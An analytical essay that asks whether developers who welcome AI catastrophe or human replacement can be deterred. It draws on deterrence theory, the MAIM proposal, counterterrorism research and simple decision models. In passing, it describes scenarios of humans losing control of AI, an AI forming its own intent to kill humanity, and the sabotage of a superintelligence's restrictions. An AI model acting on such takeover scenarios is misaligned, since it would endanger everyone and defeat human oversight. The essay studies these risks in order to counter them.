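# Can developers who welcome an AI catastrophe or human replacement be deterred?

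## What deterrence is, and why these developers are a hard case

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an act by making them expect to regret it. Courts use it against burglars, and employers use it with their staff. Most of the theory comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each refrained from attacking because the other could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In all of these cases, the party being deterred could lose something it wants to keep.

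Many researchers fear that a very capable AI system could kill most people or permanently take power from them, and several proposals for restraining dangerous AI projects depend on governments sharing that fear. But some people think human extinction would be a good thing, and AI successionists think AI should inherit the world even if humans die out. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, expected the present world to end. Most people who hold such beliefs never hurt anyone, but if one of them did set out to build a system that could kill everyone, it is hard to see what threat would stop them.

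### Five ways to stop an act

Suppose a few residents of a village plan to saw down a new speed camera because they think it is a swindle to raise money. The council could announce that anyone who damages the camera will lose their driving licence. This is deterrence by punishment, which discourages an act by threatening to harm something the actor values if he goes ahead. The council could instead mount the camera on a thick steel pole under a floodlight, so that the residents expect to fail and don't try. This is deterrence by denial, which convinces the actor that the act will probably fail or take too much effort to be worth trying.

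The political scientist Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) distinguishes deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial in military strategy. Punishment mainly affects the attacker's estimate of what he will lose by attacking, and denial his estimate of the chance that the attack will succeed.

A police officer could also stop the residents' van at the end of the lane and take away the saw. That is prevention, which stops an act by physical, legal or technical means. One object can both deter and prevent. The steel pole deters a man who sees it and goes home, and it also stops one who saws until dawn without cutting through. The difference matters for what follows because prevention can work whether or not the actor changes his mind.

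The remaining two methods work by changing opinions. Persuasion changes what people want or believe, without anyone having to impose a penalty. For example, a councillor might show the residents the crash records for that stretch of road and bring them round to wanting the camera. Delegitimization weakens the belief among a group's members and sympathisers that an act is justified, and it can succeed even if their grievance remains. The chairman of the local drivers' club, who loathes the camera as much as the residents do, might tell his members that sawing down public property in the dark is a disgrace. They, and the neighbour who would have lent them the van, might still hate the camera but stop thinking that cutting it down is justified.

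### The two halves of a threat

The council's threat to take away licences implies that residents who leave the camera alone will keep theirs. If the council planned to ban the whole village from driving anyway, residents would have no reason to leave the camera alone.

The political scientists Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva, in *Deterring Terrorism* (2005/06), define a deterrence strategy as a threat or action that makes an adversary expect worse consequences from some behaviour, combined with an offer, spoken or unspoken, of an alternative state of affairs if the adversary refrains. They liken this to a bargain. Two sides whose preferences are exactly opposed cannot strike a bargain, because any outcome better for one is worse for the other.

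Analysts who forget the offer can go badly wrong. Trager and Zagorcheva illustrate this with the Cold War question of whether extra nuclear weapons would have made the other side less likely to strike first. A larger arsenal may also tempt its owner to strike first, which makes the owner's promise of peace harder to believe. The other side may then decide to attack before it is attacked. An analyst who looked only at the threat would miss this and conclude that more weapons could do no harm.

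Another villager might want to go to prison for sawing down the camera because the trial would make him famous. The penalty gives him a reason to do it. The warnings that normally discourage recklessness with AI have much the same effect on a developer who wants humanity gone. He would count it as success if his system killed everyone, himself included, so telling him that it may do so doesn't deter him. Nor does the promise of a safe, continuing human world if he stops, since that is what he is trying to end.

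### The fear that AI deterrence proposals take for granted

The best-known scheme for restraining AI development by threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It aims to hold back superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that saw a rival getting close to building it would threaten to sabotage the rival's project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) outlines how such sabotage might escalate, from cyberattacks and corrupting a model in training to destroying data centres or chip supply chains.

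*Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies two dangers that would give a state reason to go along with this scheme: the risks of advanced AI itself and the prospect of an opponent gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Governments fear both. The paper also expresses doubt that the scheme could do more than slow AI progress.

A group at RAND, an American policy research institute, objected that the offer is weak because a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that even if a rival raced for superintelligence "at all costs", other states could tie their threats to the riskiest methods, above all AI research with no humans in the loop, which would give the rival a reason to choose something safer. The rival would also have to spend money on protecting its data centres that it could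 have spent on research. They doubt that any state would keep racing under these conditions.

That may be right about states, but the rival in their example wants to dominate the world and so needs it to survive. A developer who hoped for catastrophe would be drawn to the methods listed as riskiest. For example, Hendrycks and Khoja single out fully automated AI research partly because humans could lose control of what it produces, and he would want that to happen.

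A little algebra shows how completely the logic turns over. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the race to build artificial general intelligence with a nuclear standoff, in which each side decides whether to strike first. Let V be what a successful first strike is worth to the attacker, π the chance that it disarms the enemy, D the damage the attacker suffers from retaliation if it does not, and I the outlay on the attack. Striking breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the prize has to exceed

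V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

before an attack makes sense. Take π = 0.2, I = 1 and D = 100, in any units. The threshold is 405. Double the damage to 200 and it rises to 805, which is how a more terrible war makes for a steadier peace. Now suppose the attacker counts the damage as a gain of 100, so that D becomes −100. The threshold drops to −395, meaning that he would attack even if victory itself were worth nothing to him. Doubling the devastation takes it down to −795. Certain retaliation, which in the ordinary case pushes the threshold up without limit, now guarantees him what he came for.

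The attacker in this calculation can be rational. He weighs costs and benefits as carefully as anyone else, but counts ruin as a benefit. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that their scheme needs "rational actors", but it also needs those actors to dislike ruin.

Even a developer who wants a catastrophe wants his project to work, so the prospect of losing it to sabotage might still deter him. That would be deterrence by denial, while actually carrying out the sabotage would be prevention. But both the threat and the act need a target. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development currently takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that states cannot easily bury them. A small group running a copied model on rented or second-hand machines would give a saboteur much less to aim at.

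Proponents of AI deterrence mostly accept this limit. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang leave terrorism to a different part of their strategy, nonproliferation, which is concerned with what rogue actors are able to do rather than what they intend. Barnett and Scher observe that retaliatory costs are hard to impose on some actors, such as suicide terrorists, and conclude that society would have to actually defend itself against each dangerous technology. A newer American agenda, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), calls for a national AI deterrence strategy, but one aimed at foreign states. The responses it suggests, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, would have little effect on a group with no exports or embassies.

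### What a dangerous developer would need

If developers' intentions can't be influenced, much depends on whether they have the computing power, model weights (the trained numbers that make up an AI model), skilled people or AI agents, and time they need. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) is reassuring about computing power and worrying about the rest. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. But running a finished model takes only a few chips, and the weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Few researchers can push the frontier forward, so a secret project would have trouble hiring them unnoticed, but AI companies are racing to automate that research. Training also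 gets easier with time, because better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability. Estimates of that reduction run from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and even at threefold, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train would take about 370 after three years. A group that cannot train its own model can also wait for somebody to publish one. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at eight to ten months on tests whose questions are not public. Barnett does not consider existing systems catastrophically dangerous, but thinks that if a developer released one that was, it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running it.

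So capability controls can delay these developers, but nobody knows for how long. That makes the older question of whether threats can work on them at all important in practice.

### The same doubt after 2001

Governments last asked that question seriously after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us*, a chapter of the 2002 National Security Strategy, the Bush administration contrasted the Soviet Union, a cautious opponent that generally wanted to keep what it had, with terrorists who sought martyrdom and had no state to defend. The administration declared that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work" against such an enemy and claimed the right to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar move, describing their own scheme as preemption.

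Researchers were nearly as pessimistic, though with more qualifications. Davis and Jenkins (2002), in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, a RAND study for the Pentagon's research agency, called deterrence "both too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism. Part of their reasoning was that the United States had no trade to offer these organisations, because it was trying to eradicate them and they knew it. Davis and Jenkins also distinguished terrorists with practical political goals from those driven by the action itself or by religious commitment. They thought a state must usually eradicate, deflect or isolate the second kind.

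But they also described Al Qaeda as a system of leaders, financiers, recruiters, foot soldiers and sympathisers, in which a wealthy backer living comfortably might well give way to a threat that would not move bin Laden. They proposed a range of ways to influence such people, from co-opting and persuading them to crushing one group to impress the next. The National Research Council's *Discouraging Terrorism* (2002) reached a broadly similar conclusion. It judged direct threats to terrorists to be of limited use, and warned that some groups might welcome retaliation because it helps them recruit. It also listed things that terrorists still value, including their families, comrades, money and vision of the future.

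Within a few years, critics were openly challenging the sceptical view. Trager and Zagorcheva disputed its three main arguments, which were that terrorists are irrational, that people willing to die fear nothing, and that nobody can find them to retaliate. They replied that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose means that serve them, that many of the people who support an attack care about it less than the attackers do, and that a state can threaten a group's political aims without knowing where its members are.

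The last of these answers is the hardest to apply to AI. It works on a movement that wants something a government can grant or withhold, such as self-rule or the departure of foreign troops, but someone who wants humanity to end has no such demand. The point about supporters applies more easily. A project to build or run a dangerous AI system may depend on engineers, donors and landlords, most of whom presumably expect and want to go on living.

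## Who might want humanity to end or be replaced

The developer imagined so far wants everyone dead, including himself, but very few people want exactly that. Some kind of end to humanity might appeal to a prophet who expects to lead the survivors, a philosopher who thinks it would be kinder if people stopped having children, or an engineer who wants machines to replace humans. But each would hate other kinds of end, so governments and colleagues have something to threaten them with or warn them about.

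People who might want humanity to end or be replaced differ in what exactly they want, whether they would act to cause it, what they would still mind losing, and whether they would count a failed or botched catastrophe as a success. The last difference is easy to overlook. An AI system might kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest in misery, or kill everyone and then break down, and someone who had hoped for a catastrophe might be appalled by either outcome.

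| Kind of actor | What they want | Would they act to cause it? | What they would still mind losing | Would a botched catastrophe count as success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnicidal actor | The death of all or nearly all human beings | Yes, given the means | The chance to finish; sometimes other species | Partly, if deaths are the point |
| Apocalyptic group that expects to survive | The end of the present world and a new one for the chosen | Only if it thinks it must start the end itself | Its members, its leader and a habitable Earth | No, if the chosen die too |
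| Pro-extinctionist | An end to suffering or ecological harm | Almost never by force | The welfare of people and animals alive now | No, if it adds to the harm |
| AI successionist | A world that AI inherits | Some build AI; few call for killing | The successor and its prospects | No, if the successor fails or is worthless |
| Person who accepts the risk | Something else, such as profit or beating a rival | They take the gamble but hope to win it | Everything that most people value | No |

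### Omnicidal actors and apocalyptic groups

In *Existential Terrorism*, the terrorism researchers Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) study groups and individuals outside government who might try to cause human extinction or a worldwide collapse of civilisation. They think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity. Someone in despair might want to kill everyone else along with himself, as some murderers kill their families before themselves. Someone with a severe mental illness might believe he has received orders to end the world. Others might conclude that the world should end, reasoning from beliefs that make sense only to them.

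Kallenborn and Ackerman find some reassurance in how hard it would be for one person to end humanity. A conspiracy needs several people who share the aim, and the usual reasons for joining a violent group, such as family loyalty, a love affair or a taste for danger, would rarely lead anyone to accept the death of everybody. The remaining motive is shared ideology, and few ideologies call for extinction. But this is reassuring only if a plotter needs human accomplices, and AI agents that can do skilled work make that less likely.

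Even people who want everyone dead may also care about something else. The Gaia Liberation Front, a radical environmentalist group, called humanity a "virus" and a "cancer" in its manifesto. (The manifesto shares its subtitle, *A Modest Proposal*, with Jonathan Swift's satire, so it is hard to know how serious the group was.) A 1989 article in the *Earth First! Journal* called for research into a way to eliminate humans, but said the method must not harm any other species. Anyone who sincerely held this view would consider it a defeat if an AI system killed humanity and then covered the forests with solar panels. Someone who wants revenge on humanity would be harder to disappoint, because even a catastrophe that stopped halfway would give them much of what they wanted.

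Apocalyptic groups expect the present world to end, and many expect to be around afterwards. Kallenborn and Ackerman use the term "cathartic utopianism" for the belief that a corrupt world must perish to make way for a better one. They find it in extreme strands of most major religions, in some new religious movements and in some groups that expect rescue by extraterrestrials. Most believers are content to prepare and wait. The danger comes from those who think they must bring about the end themselves, as Aum Shinrikyo's leader came to believe. Heaven's Gate, an American group that Kallenborn and Ackerman put in the same category, killed only its own members.

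A group that plans to survive the catastrophe it causes has to rule out some methods. RISE, another radical environmentalist group, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that this plan needed a habitable planet, so RISE had reason to avoid any method that would make the Earth uninhabitable. Such a group would also have reason to avoid an uncontrollable superintelligence, since it might kill the intended survivors along with everyone else. Warning that nobody could control a superintelligence might therefore discourage such a group, even though the same warning encourages an omnicidal developer.

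The prospect of an AI catastrophe would not discourage a leader who was sure he could control the AI. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider someone who wants to rule the world and releases a superintelligence because he believes it shares his ideology. The prospect would also have little effect on believers who expect all physical life to end and their souls to live on.

### Preferring a world without people

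Someone can think extinction would be good without wanting to kill people. The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, as one might distinguish dying from being dead, and sorts views about extinction into three groups.

On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad. It would be terrible if an AI system killed everyone, because of the suffering and the lives cut short, but nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely chose not to have children. On further-loss views, the absence of people is also a loss in itself, because there would be no future happiness, science or art. Some philosophers who hold these views think this loss would be far greater than the billions of deaths. Pro-extinctionists think a world without people would be better than one where humanity continues, usually because it would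 end human suffering or the damage people do to other species.

Nearly all pro-extinctionists think murdering humanity would be wrong. The philosopher David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence always harms the person who is born, accepts a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, but not a "killing-extinction". The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement has the motto "May we live long and die out". Someone who takes "live long" seriously would oppose an AI catastrophe, and it would be worse still if it stopped short of extinction, leaving billions of people dead and the survivors suffering more than before.

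The nineteenth-century philosopher Eduard von Hartmann wanted to end all life in the universe and urged civilisation to keep advancing until it discovered how. By his standards, an AI system that killed humanity next year but left the animals alive would be a setback, because it would remove the only species that might have found a way to end all life.

The worrying version of this outlook is strong negative utilitarianism, which holds that the overriding moral aim is to minimise suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that the theory would approve of a "benevolent world-exploder", someone who killed everyone to end their pain. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group or individual who had explicitly adopted the theory as a platform, but they wrote before a man with similar ideas bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in 2025. Even so, Torres's three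 families describe what people think of an outcome, which is a poor guide to whether they would kill to bring it about.

### Handing the world to AI

AI successionists want humanity to be replaced by something they expect to be better. In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres distinguishes them from pessimists and radical environmentalists, who want there to be no more creatures like us. Torres counts a co-founder of Google and several senior AI researchers among the successionists. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that if people could create artificial beings with better lives than ours, humanity should engineer its own extinction so that the planet's resources could go to those beings.

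Torres considers successionists more dangerous than other pro-extinctionists because most pessimists and environmentalists insist that extinction be voluntary, while a successionist who sees the takeover as the next step in cosmic evolution may not mind if people object. But Torres is a critic who openly sides with "Team Human", and someone could accept an involuntary takeover without planning one. Torres also groups successionists with accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. The two groups overlap, but many accelerationists simply want the technology soon and expect to enjoy it. One issue of a newsletter from the "effective accelerationist" movement described human flourishing as a core value, while another described the movement as not "human-centric".

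A developer's public statements may not show whether he is a successionist. Some philosophers use "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even artificial ones. A developer who uses the word this way can sincerely say that he opposes human extinction while working towards a world with no *Homo sapiens* in it. Asking him what should happen to the people alive now, and whether they should have a say in it, is more revealing.

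### Accepting the risk

Some people would be horrified by a catastrophe but are still willing to risk one. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by Nick Bostrom, illustrates this with the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had instead shown a 1 per cent chance of killing everything on Earth, and if settling the matter would have taken another ten years. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would build one first.

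Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligence could force a leading developer to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless. Such a developer can do as much damage as one who wants to kill everyone, but he fears the same things as everybody else. Penalties can deter him, and so can a credible assurance that his rivals will stop too.

A developer who thinks catastrophe is inevitable is a more difficult case. If he believes that someone will build the fatal system whatever he does, it seems to him that stopping would save nobody. Warnings about the end of the world then give him little reason to stop, though he may still want to avoid prison in the time he thinks is left.

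### Where deliberate killing fits among AI catastrophes

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies omnicide scenarios, in which all or almost all humans are killed, by who, if anyone, intended to kill. It has one category for unintentional omnicide and four for intentional omnicide, by states, institutions, individuals and AI. A scenario that fits more than one category goes in the first that applies, in that order. An omnicide counts as intentional even if the killer meant to kill only some people, just as a murderer who kills bystanders by mistake is still guilty of murder.

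Most of the actors described above fit this scheme. RISE would come under individuals, even though it meant to spare a few people. A developer who merely accepted the risk would come under unintentional omnicide, or under AI if his system formed its own intent to kill. Benatar's proposed extinction through childlessness falls outside the scheme because Critch and Tsimerman exclude falling birth rates.

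A successionist could fall into several categories. If he wanted people killed to make room for machines, he would belong with the individuals. Critch and Tsimerman list four motives such people might have: a "fresh start" for AI, punishing humanity for its evils, ending suffering and enjoying the ultimate form of power. If he wanted humanity to fade away peacefully but his system decided to kill everyone, that would be omnicide by AI.

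Critch and Tsimerman describe a scenario for individuals in which small groups rehearse their attack with AI systems in a simulated world until they have worked out everything that might go wrong. They offer this as a possibility and don't say how likely it is. Even if every omnicidal person could be deterred, the other four categories in their scheme would still need to be addressed.

### How many people would do it?

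Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He thinks they plausibly make up more than one in a million people, or over 8,000 worldwide. He has no data for this figure, but argues that people vary so much that, for almost any terrible act, someone would choose to do it, whether from hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity.

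The closest evidence comes from surveys on what psychologists call the need for chaos, a desire to destroy the established order and begin again. In 2021, the political scientist Kevin Arceneaux and his team found that about 15 per cent of Americans are drawn to chaos, according to Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn*. One statement on the questionnaire is about fantasising that a natural disaster wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. Agreeing with it is alarming, but the fantasy is about a disaster that nobody causes, so the finding doesn't mean that tens of millions of Americans would commit mass murder.

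In *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, Bertrams and Krispenz (2026) tested a translated questionnaire on 817 people. They found two closely related attitudes, enjoyment of destruction and a wish for chaos in order to rebuild. This distinction loosely resembles the one between an omnicidal actor and a group that expects to survive. People with higher scores were more inclined to justify political violence. But Bertrams and Krispenz note that in earlier research with the original seven-question version, the most common score was the lowest possible.

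Fitz, Stecula and colleagues (2025) note in *Mindset to gain?* that nobody knows how often such attitudes lead to action, and that surveys tend to overstate support for political violence when they ask about it in the abstract. They also tested how people with a high need for chaos handle risk, asking 2,704 Americans to choose between two hypothetical deals to raise the government's debt limit. Some participants could accept the certain loss of 4 million jobs, or gamble on a one-in-three chance of losing none and a two-in-three chance of losing 6 million. People with a low need for chaos tended to gamble, while people with a high need for chaos tended to take the certain loss. A second experiment, with 3,002 people, found the same pattern. In these experiments, people with a high need for chaos did not behave as though they had nothing left to lose, though a hypothetical choice about jobs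 is very different from mass murder.

So the size of the residual is a guess, and how much it matters depends on how many people have the means to destroy the world. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), Torres compared two worlds. In one, nearly everybody has access to many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world. In the other, there is only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. The second world isn't necessarily safer, because safety also depends on what the people in each world want.

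Bostrom's figure is one in a million. If 5,000 people had the skills and equipment to build a system that could kill everyone, and they were no different from the general public, there would be about a 0.5 per cent chance that at least one of them was willing. If a hundred million people could do it, about a hundred would be willing. This is why Bostrom worries about the residual mainly when a technology is cheap and easy to use.

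This calculation is weak because it assumes that the people with the means are like everyone else. AI developers are not a random sample of humanity, and someone who wants AI to replace people has an obvious reason to work in AI. Screening can counteract this. Bostrom thinks closer checks on applicants could noticeably reduce the danger while only a small group of specialists can use a new technology.

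Once the means to devastate civilisation are widespread, reducing the number of people willing to use them helps little. Bostrom estimates that halving that number would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many willing people it would take. A simple example gives the same figures. Suppose a thousand people are willing, and the number needed is somewhere between one and a thousand, with each tenfold range equally likely. A thousand people would certainly be enough, and five hundred would be enough about 90 per cent of the time. If a million people were willing and the number needed were between one and a million, with each tenfold range again equally likely, halving the number willing would leave about 95 per cent of the risk.

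Bostrom concludes that for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught. This follows partly from his definition of the residual as people who would go ahead even if they suffered greatly for it. Some of them might still be deterred by a threat to something else they care about, such as their cause.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term. A direct attack would take extraordinary skill and resources. Sabotaging a safeguard, such as by removing the restrictions on a superintelligence, might take much less, but it would only matter if a catastrophe were already close. Ordinary terrorism could also make extinction more likely by accident, if it distracted governments from a greater danger or provoked them into acting recklessly.

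They wrote this in 2023, when they could treat superintelligence, like self-replicating nanorobots, as a speculative technology. They recognised that their estimate depended on what building a superintelligence would require. Even if that took an enormous data centre, a radicalised computer scientist who already worked in one might be able to do it.

### A successionist who fears the wrong successor

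An engineer who wants wiser and happier artificial minds to replace humanity is a successionist, even if he would be horrified to see it replaced by a machine that felt nothing and filled the galaxy with paperclips. Yet he would answer the question about botched catastrophes as most people do, because if his system killed everyone and turned out to be worthless, he would have lost both humanity and the future he wanted in its place.

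That gives him a reason to be careful. Suppose he values a flourishing successor at 100, a worthless one at −100 and the present human world at 0. If he thinks his system has a 60 per cent chance of turning out well, building it now is worth 20 to him. If ten more years of research would raise the chance to 80 per cent, waiting is worth 60. He should therefore wait, unless he expects a less careful rival to build a successor first, in which case he faces the same dilemma as Bostrom's bomb-makers.

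A successionist who wanted only conscious machines to replace us would stop if he learned that his system had no inner life. But nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine, so he could easily persuade himself that his system was conscious. A successionist who thought that any machine more intelligent than us deserved to inherit the world would see no reason to wait, even if he learned that the machine wasn't conscious.

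## The argument that they cannot be deterred

A successionist who doubts his own machine has a reason to hold back. The case for giving up on threats is strongest against a developer with no such doubts, who wants everyone dead and doesn't mind how it happens. The argument has four steps:

1. Deterrence needs an outcome that both sides prefer to doing their worst to each other.
2. The developer wants the outcome that everyone else most wants to avoid.
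3. He values that outcome above his life, his liberty and anything else he could lose.
4. So no threat or offer can move him.

The argument is valid, so anyone who hopes to deter such a developer has to find a fault in one of its premises.

### No bargain with an exact opposite

Trager and Zagorcheva argue that deterrence of any kind works only if the person being threatened understands the threat and is influenced enough by costs and benefits when he decides what to do. For deterrence by punishment, the government must also be able to harm something he values more than what he expects to gain by acting. He must believe that the government will carry out the threat if he acts and will leave him alone if he doesn't.

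These conditions can't all hold if the two sides' preferences are exactly opposed, because there is no bargain they could strike. Trager and Zagorcheva quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that if each side delighted in the other's pain, "we would just proceed to hurt and frustrate each other". A government in that position would gain by hurting its enemy whether or not the enemy complied. The enemy would know this, so it would have no reason to comply.

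A promise of restraint can be hard to believe even in less extreme cases. Al-Qaeda, for example, would have had trouble believing any such promise from the United States. A developer who had told his colleagues that he wanted humanity dead would have similar doubts, because no sensible government would stop watching him just because he had stopped work. It could still offer to keep him out of prison.

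But exactly opposed goals only rule out a bargain. Two football teams want opposite results, yet strikers rarely shoot from the halfway line, because the shot would almost certainly miss and give the ball away. The defenders have made shooting a bad idea without offering the striker anything in return for holding back. Similarly, a developer with whom no government could strike a deal might still leave a project alone because it looked hopeless.

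### Wanting the worst outcome most

Some people's aims do seem to leave nothing to negotiate. Some of the killers imagined by Critch and Tsimerman want to avenge genocides, which no government could undo. Wilner (2008), in *Global Counterterrorism*, quotes Hussein Mussawi, a founder of the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, as saying that the movement was not fighting to be recognised or offered something but "to wipe out the enemy".

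Even so, a developer can want the worst outcome most without having preferences exactly opposed to everyone else's. Suppose there are three possible outcomes: the developer destroys humanity, he tries but fails and goes to prison, or he never tries. A government likes the first least and the last most. The developer likes the first most. But if he would rather never try than fail and go to prison, he and the government agree about which of those two is better, and the threat of prison could deter him. His preferences are exactly opposed to the government's only if he would rather fail and go to prison than never try.

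A group's stated ultimate aims can also be a poor guide to the deals it will accept. In 1996 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon to try to break Hezbollah, and 400,000 people fled north. The bombardment didn't stop Hezbollah's rockets. The fighting ended with an American-brokered agreement under which Hezbollah would not attack targets inside Israel, while Israel and its Lebanese allies would not attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva judged about a decade later that the agreement had generally worked, although Hezbollah had gone on fighting Israeli forces inside Lebanon. Israel and Hezbollah went to war again in 2006. Anyone who had taken Mussawi at his word would have expected no agreement, but Hezbollah had supporters and territory to think about, which an omnicidal developer might not.

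### Valuing the goal above life

In 2002 a Chechen suicide squad seized a Moscow theatre, and its spokesperson told the hostages that the attackers wanted to die more than the hostages wanted to live. The following year, the journalist Fareed Zakaria asked how anyone could deter a person who is "willing, indeed eager, to die". Suicide attacks were becoming more common. Trager and Zagorcheva cite a count of 41 in the 1980s, 100 in the 1990s and 174 in the four years from 2000 to 2003.

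They treat terrorists' motivation as a more serious obstacle than irrationality or the difficulty of finding terrorists to punish. They define motivation as how far terrorists value their political goals above things such as life, liberty, property and social standing. They sort groups by level of motivation and by whether anyone could meet some of the groups' goals, and match each combination with methods that might work.

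| | A government could partly meet the group's goals | It could not |
|---|---|---|
| The group values life more than its goals | Threaten its members or its goals; make attacks likely to fail | Threaten its members; make attacks likely to fail |
| The group values its goals more than life | Threaten its goals; make attacks likely to fail; gain a temporary lull | Make attacks likely to fail; gain a temporary lull |

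A developer who gambles with other people's lives for profit belongs in the top row, since he hopes to live and spend the money. The argument against deterrence puts the omnicidal developer in the bottom right corner. Trager and Zagorcheva accept that nobody can deter a group in that corner, "though they can be influenced". They also think few groups belong there, and for the United States they could name only parts of the al-Qaida network.

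Yet they recommend deterrence by denial for all four corners, including that one. The two claims are compatible only if "undeterrable" means that no threat of punishment will stop these people for good. They argue for denial partly on the grounds that well-defended targets and a refusal to make concessions give terrorists less power to coerce governments, and so less reason to attack. This doesn't apply to someone who wants extinction, because he isn't trying to coerce anybody. Denial could deter him only by convincing him that he would probably fail.

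The claim that he values catastrophe above everything he could lose leaves out that possibility. Before he acts, he can weigh only a chance of catastrophe against his liberty, and that chance may be small.

### A model of the decision

Suppose the developer makes the attempt only if

pV > (1 − p)qL + K

Here p is his chance of success and V is how much he values the catastrophe. K is what he gives up to try, in money, effort and years of his life. q is the chance that the police catch him if he fails, and L is how bad the punishment would be for him. The left-hand side is what he expects to gain. On the right, he gives up K whatever happens, but suffers L only if he fails and gets caught.

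Rearranging gives the chance of success above which he goes ahead:

p* = (qL + K) / (V + qL)

Let V = 1000, q = 0.9, L = 50 and K = 5. Then p* = 50/1045, or about 4.8 per cent. This developer values the catastrophe twenty times as much as he dreads the punishment, so he is the kind of developer the argument describes. But he will not make the attempt if he thinks his chance of success is below 4.8 per cent. Without any punishment, he would make it if he thought the chance was above 0.5 per cent.

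The numbers are invented, but two lessons hold for a wide range of them. The first is that killing everybody leaves nobody to punish the developer, whereas a bank robber who gets away with the money can still be arrested a month later. The more confident the developer is of success, the less he has to worry about prison. At a 10 per cent chance of success, it would take a punishment of about 117 to deter him, compared with the 50 he faces. At 50 per cent it would take 1,100, at 90 per cent nearly 10,000, and if he were certain of success, no punishment would deter him.

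A punishment also deters more as success becomes less likely, because the developer is more likely to suffer it and his expected gain is smaller. If he thinks he has a 20 per cent chance of success, he weighs an expected gain of 200 against an expected loss of 41, and goes ahead. If better security cuts his chance to 2 per cent, he weighs an expected gain of 20 against an expected loss of about 49, and the same punishment stops him. So it is better both to punish such people and to make their projects harder, since each makes the other more effective.

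### Threats that come early

An attack takes many steps, and the chance of success is usually lowest at the beginning. According to Trager and Zagorcheva, Mohamed Atta began planning the September 11 attacks and recruiting for them in Hamburg as early as 1996. Over the next five years he and his associates arranged money, visas, housing and flying lessons, and chose their targets. Trager and Zagorcheva conclude that governments should threaten to act at the early stages. Even people who would die for an attack that was sure to succeed may be unwilling to start one that will probably fail.

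In the model, suppose a plot has five stages, each with an even chance of going wrong. The developer starts with about a 3 per cent chance of completing it, which is below his threshold, so the threat of prison deters him. Once he has completed the first stage, his chance rises to about 6 per cent and the same threat no longer deters him, so it has to reach him before he begins.

Early in a dangerous AI project, a developer might rent computing power under a false name or steal model weights. A law against these acts would threaten him while he still had much left to do. But giving the maximum sentence for all of them would be unwise. *Crime and punishment in times of pandemics* describes the problem of "marginal deterrence". If every offence carries the highest penalty, offenders will choose the one that benefits them most. A thief who already faced life in prison for copying the weights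 would risk no heavier sentence by using them to kill people.

Early threats also affect people who are less committed than the leader, and a project may depend on those people. But the threats only work against acts that someone can detect, and the first steps of a plot are often the hardest to detect.

### Where the model breaks down

The calculation assumes that the developer places a finite value, V, on a catastrophe. If V were a billion, he would go ahead at odds of one in 20 million. If V were infinite, any chance would be enough, however severe the punishment. Someone might reason this way if he believed that humanity would otherwise cause endless suffering across the galaxy. He would remain dangerous, though he might wait if he expected even a slightly better chance next year, because that would be worth more to him than the chance he has today.

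The model also fails if the developer thinks he must try, whatever the odds. Wilner describes religious terrorists who see violence as a sacramental duty and therefore pay little attention to practical limits. If the attempt itself were worth 50 to the developer, that would offset the whole expected loss from certain failure, and he would go ahead with any chance of success, however small. Reducing his chance of success would protect other people, but it would not discourage him.

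Guilt about doing nothing has the same effect. Wilner cites the political scientist Gary Schaub's point that some people see inaction as a loss in itself. If the developer counted staying at home as a loss of 20, because he felt he was abandoning creatures in pain, his threshold would fall from 4.8 to about 2.9 per cent. If he counted it as a loss of 50, the threshold would disappear.

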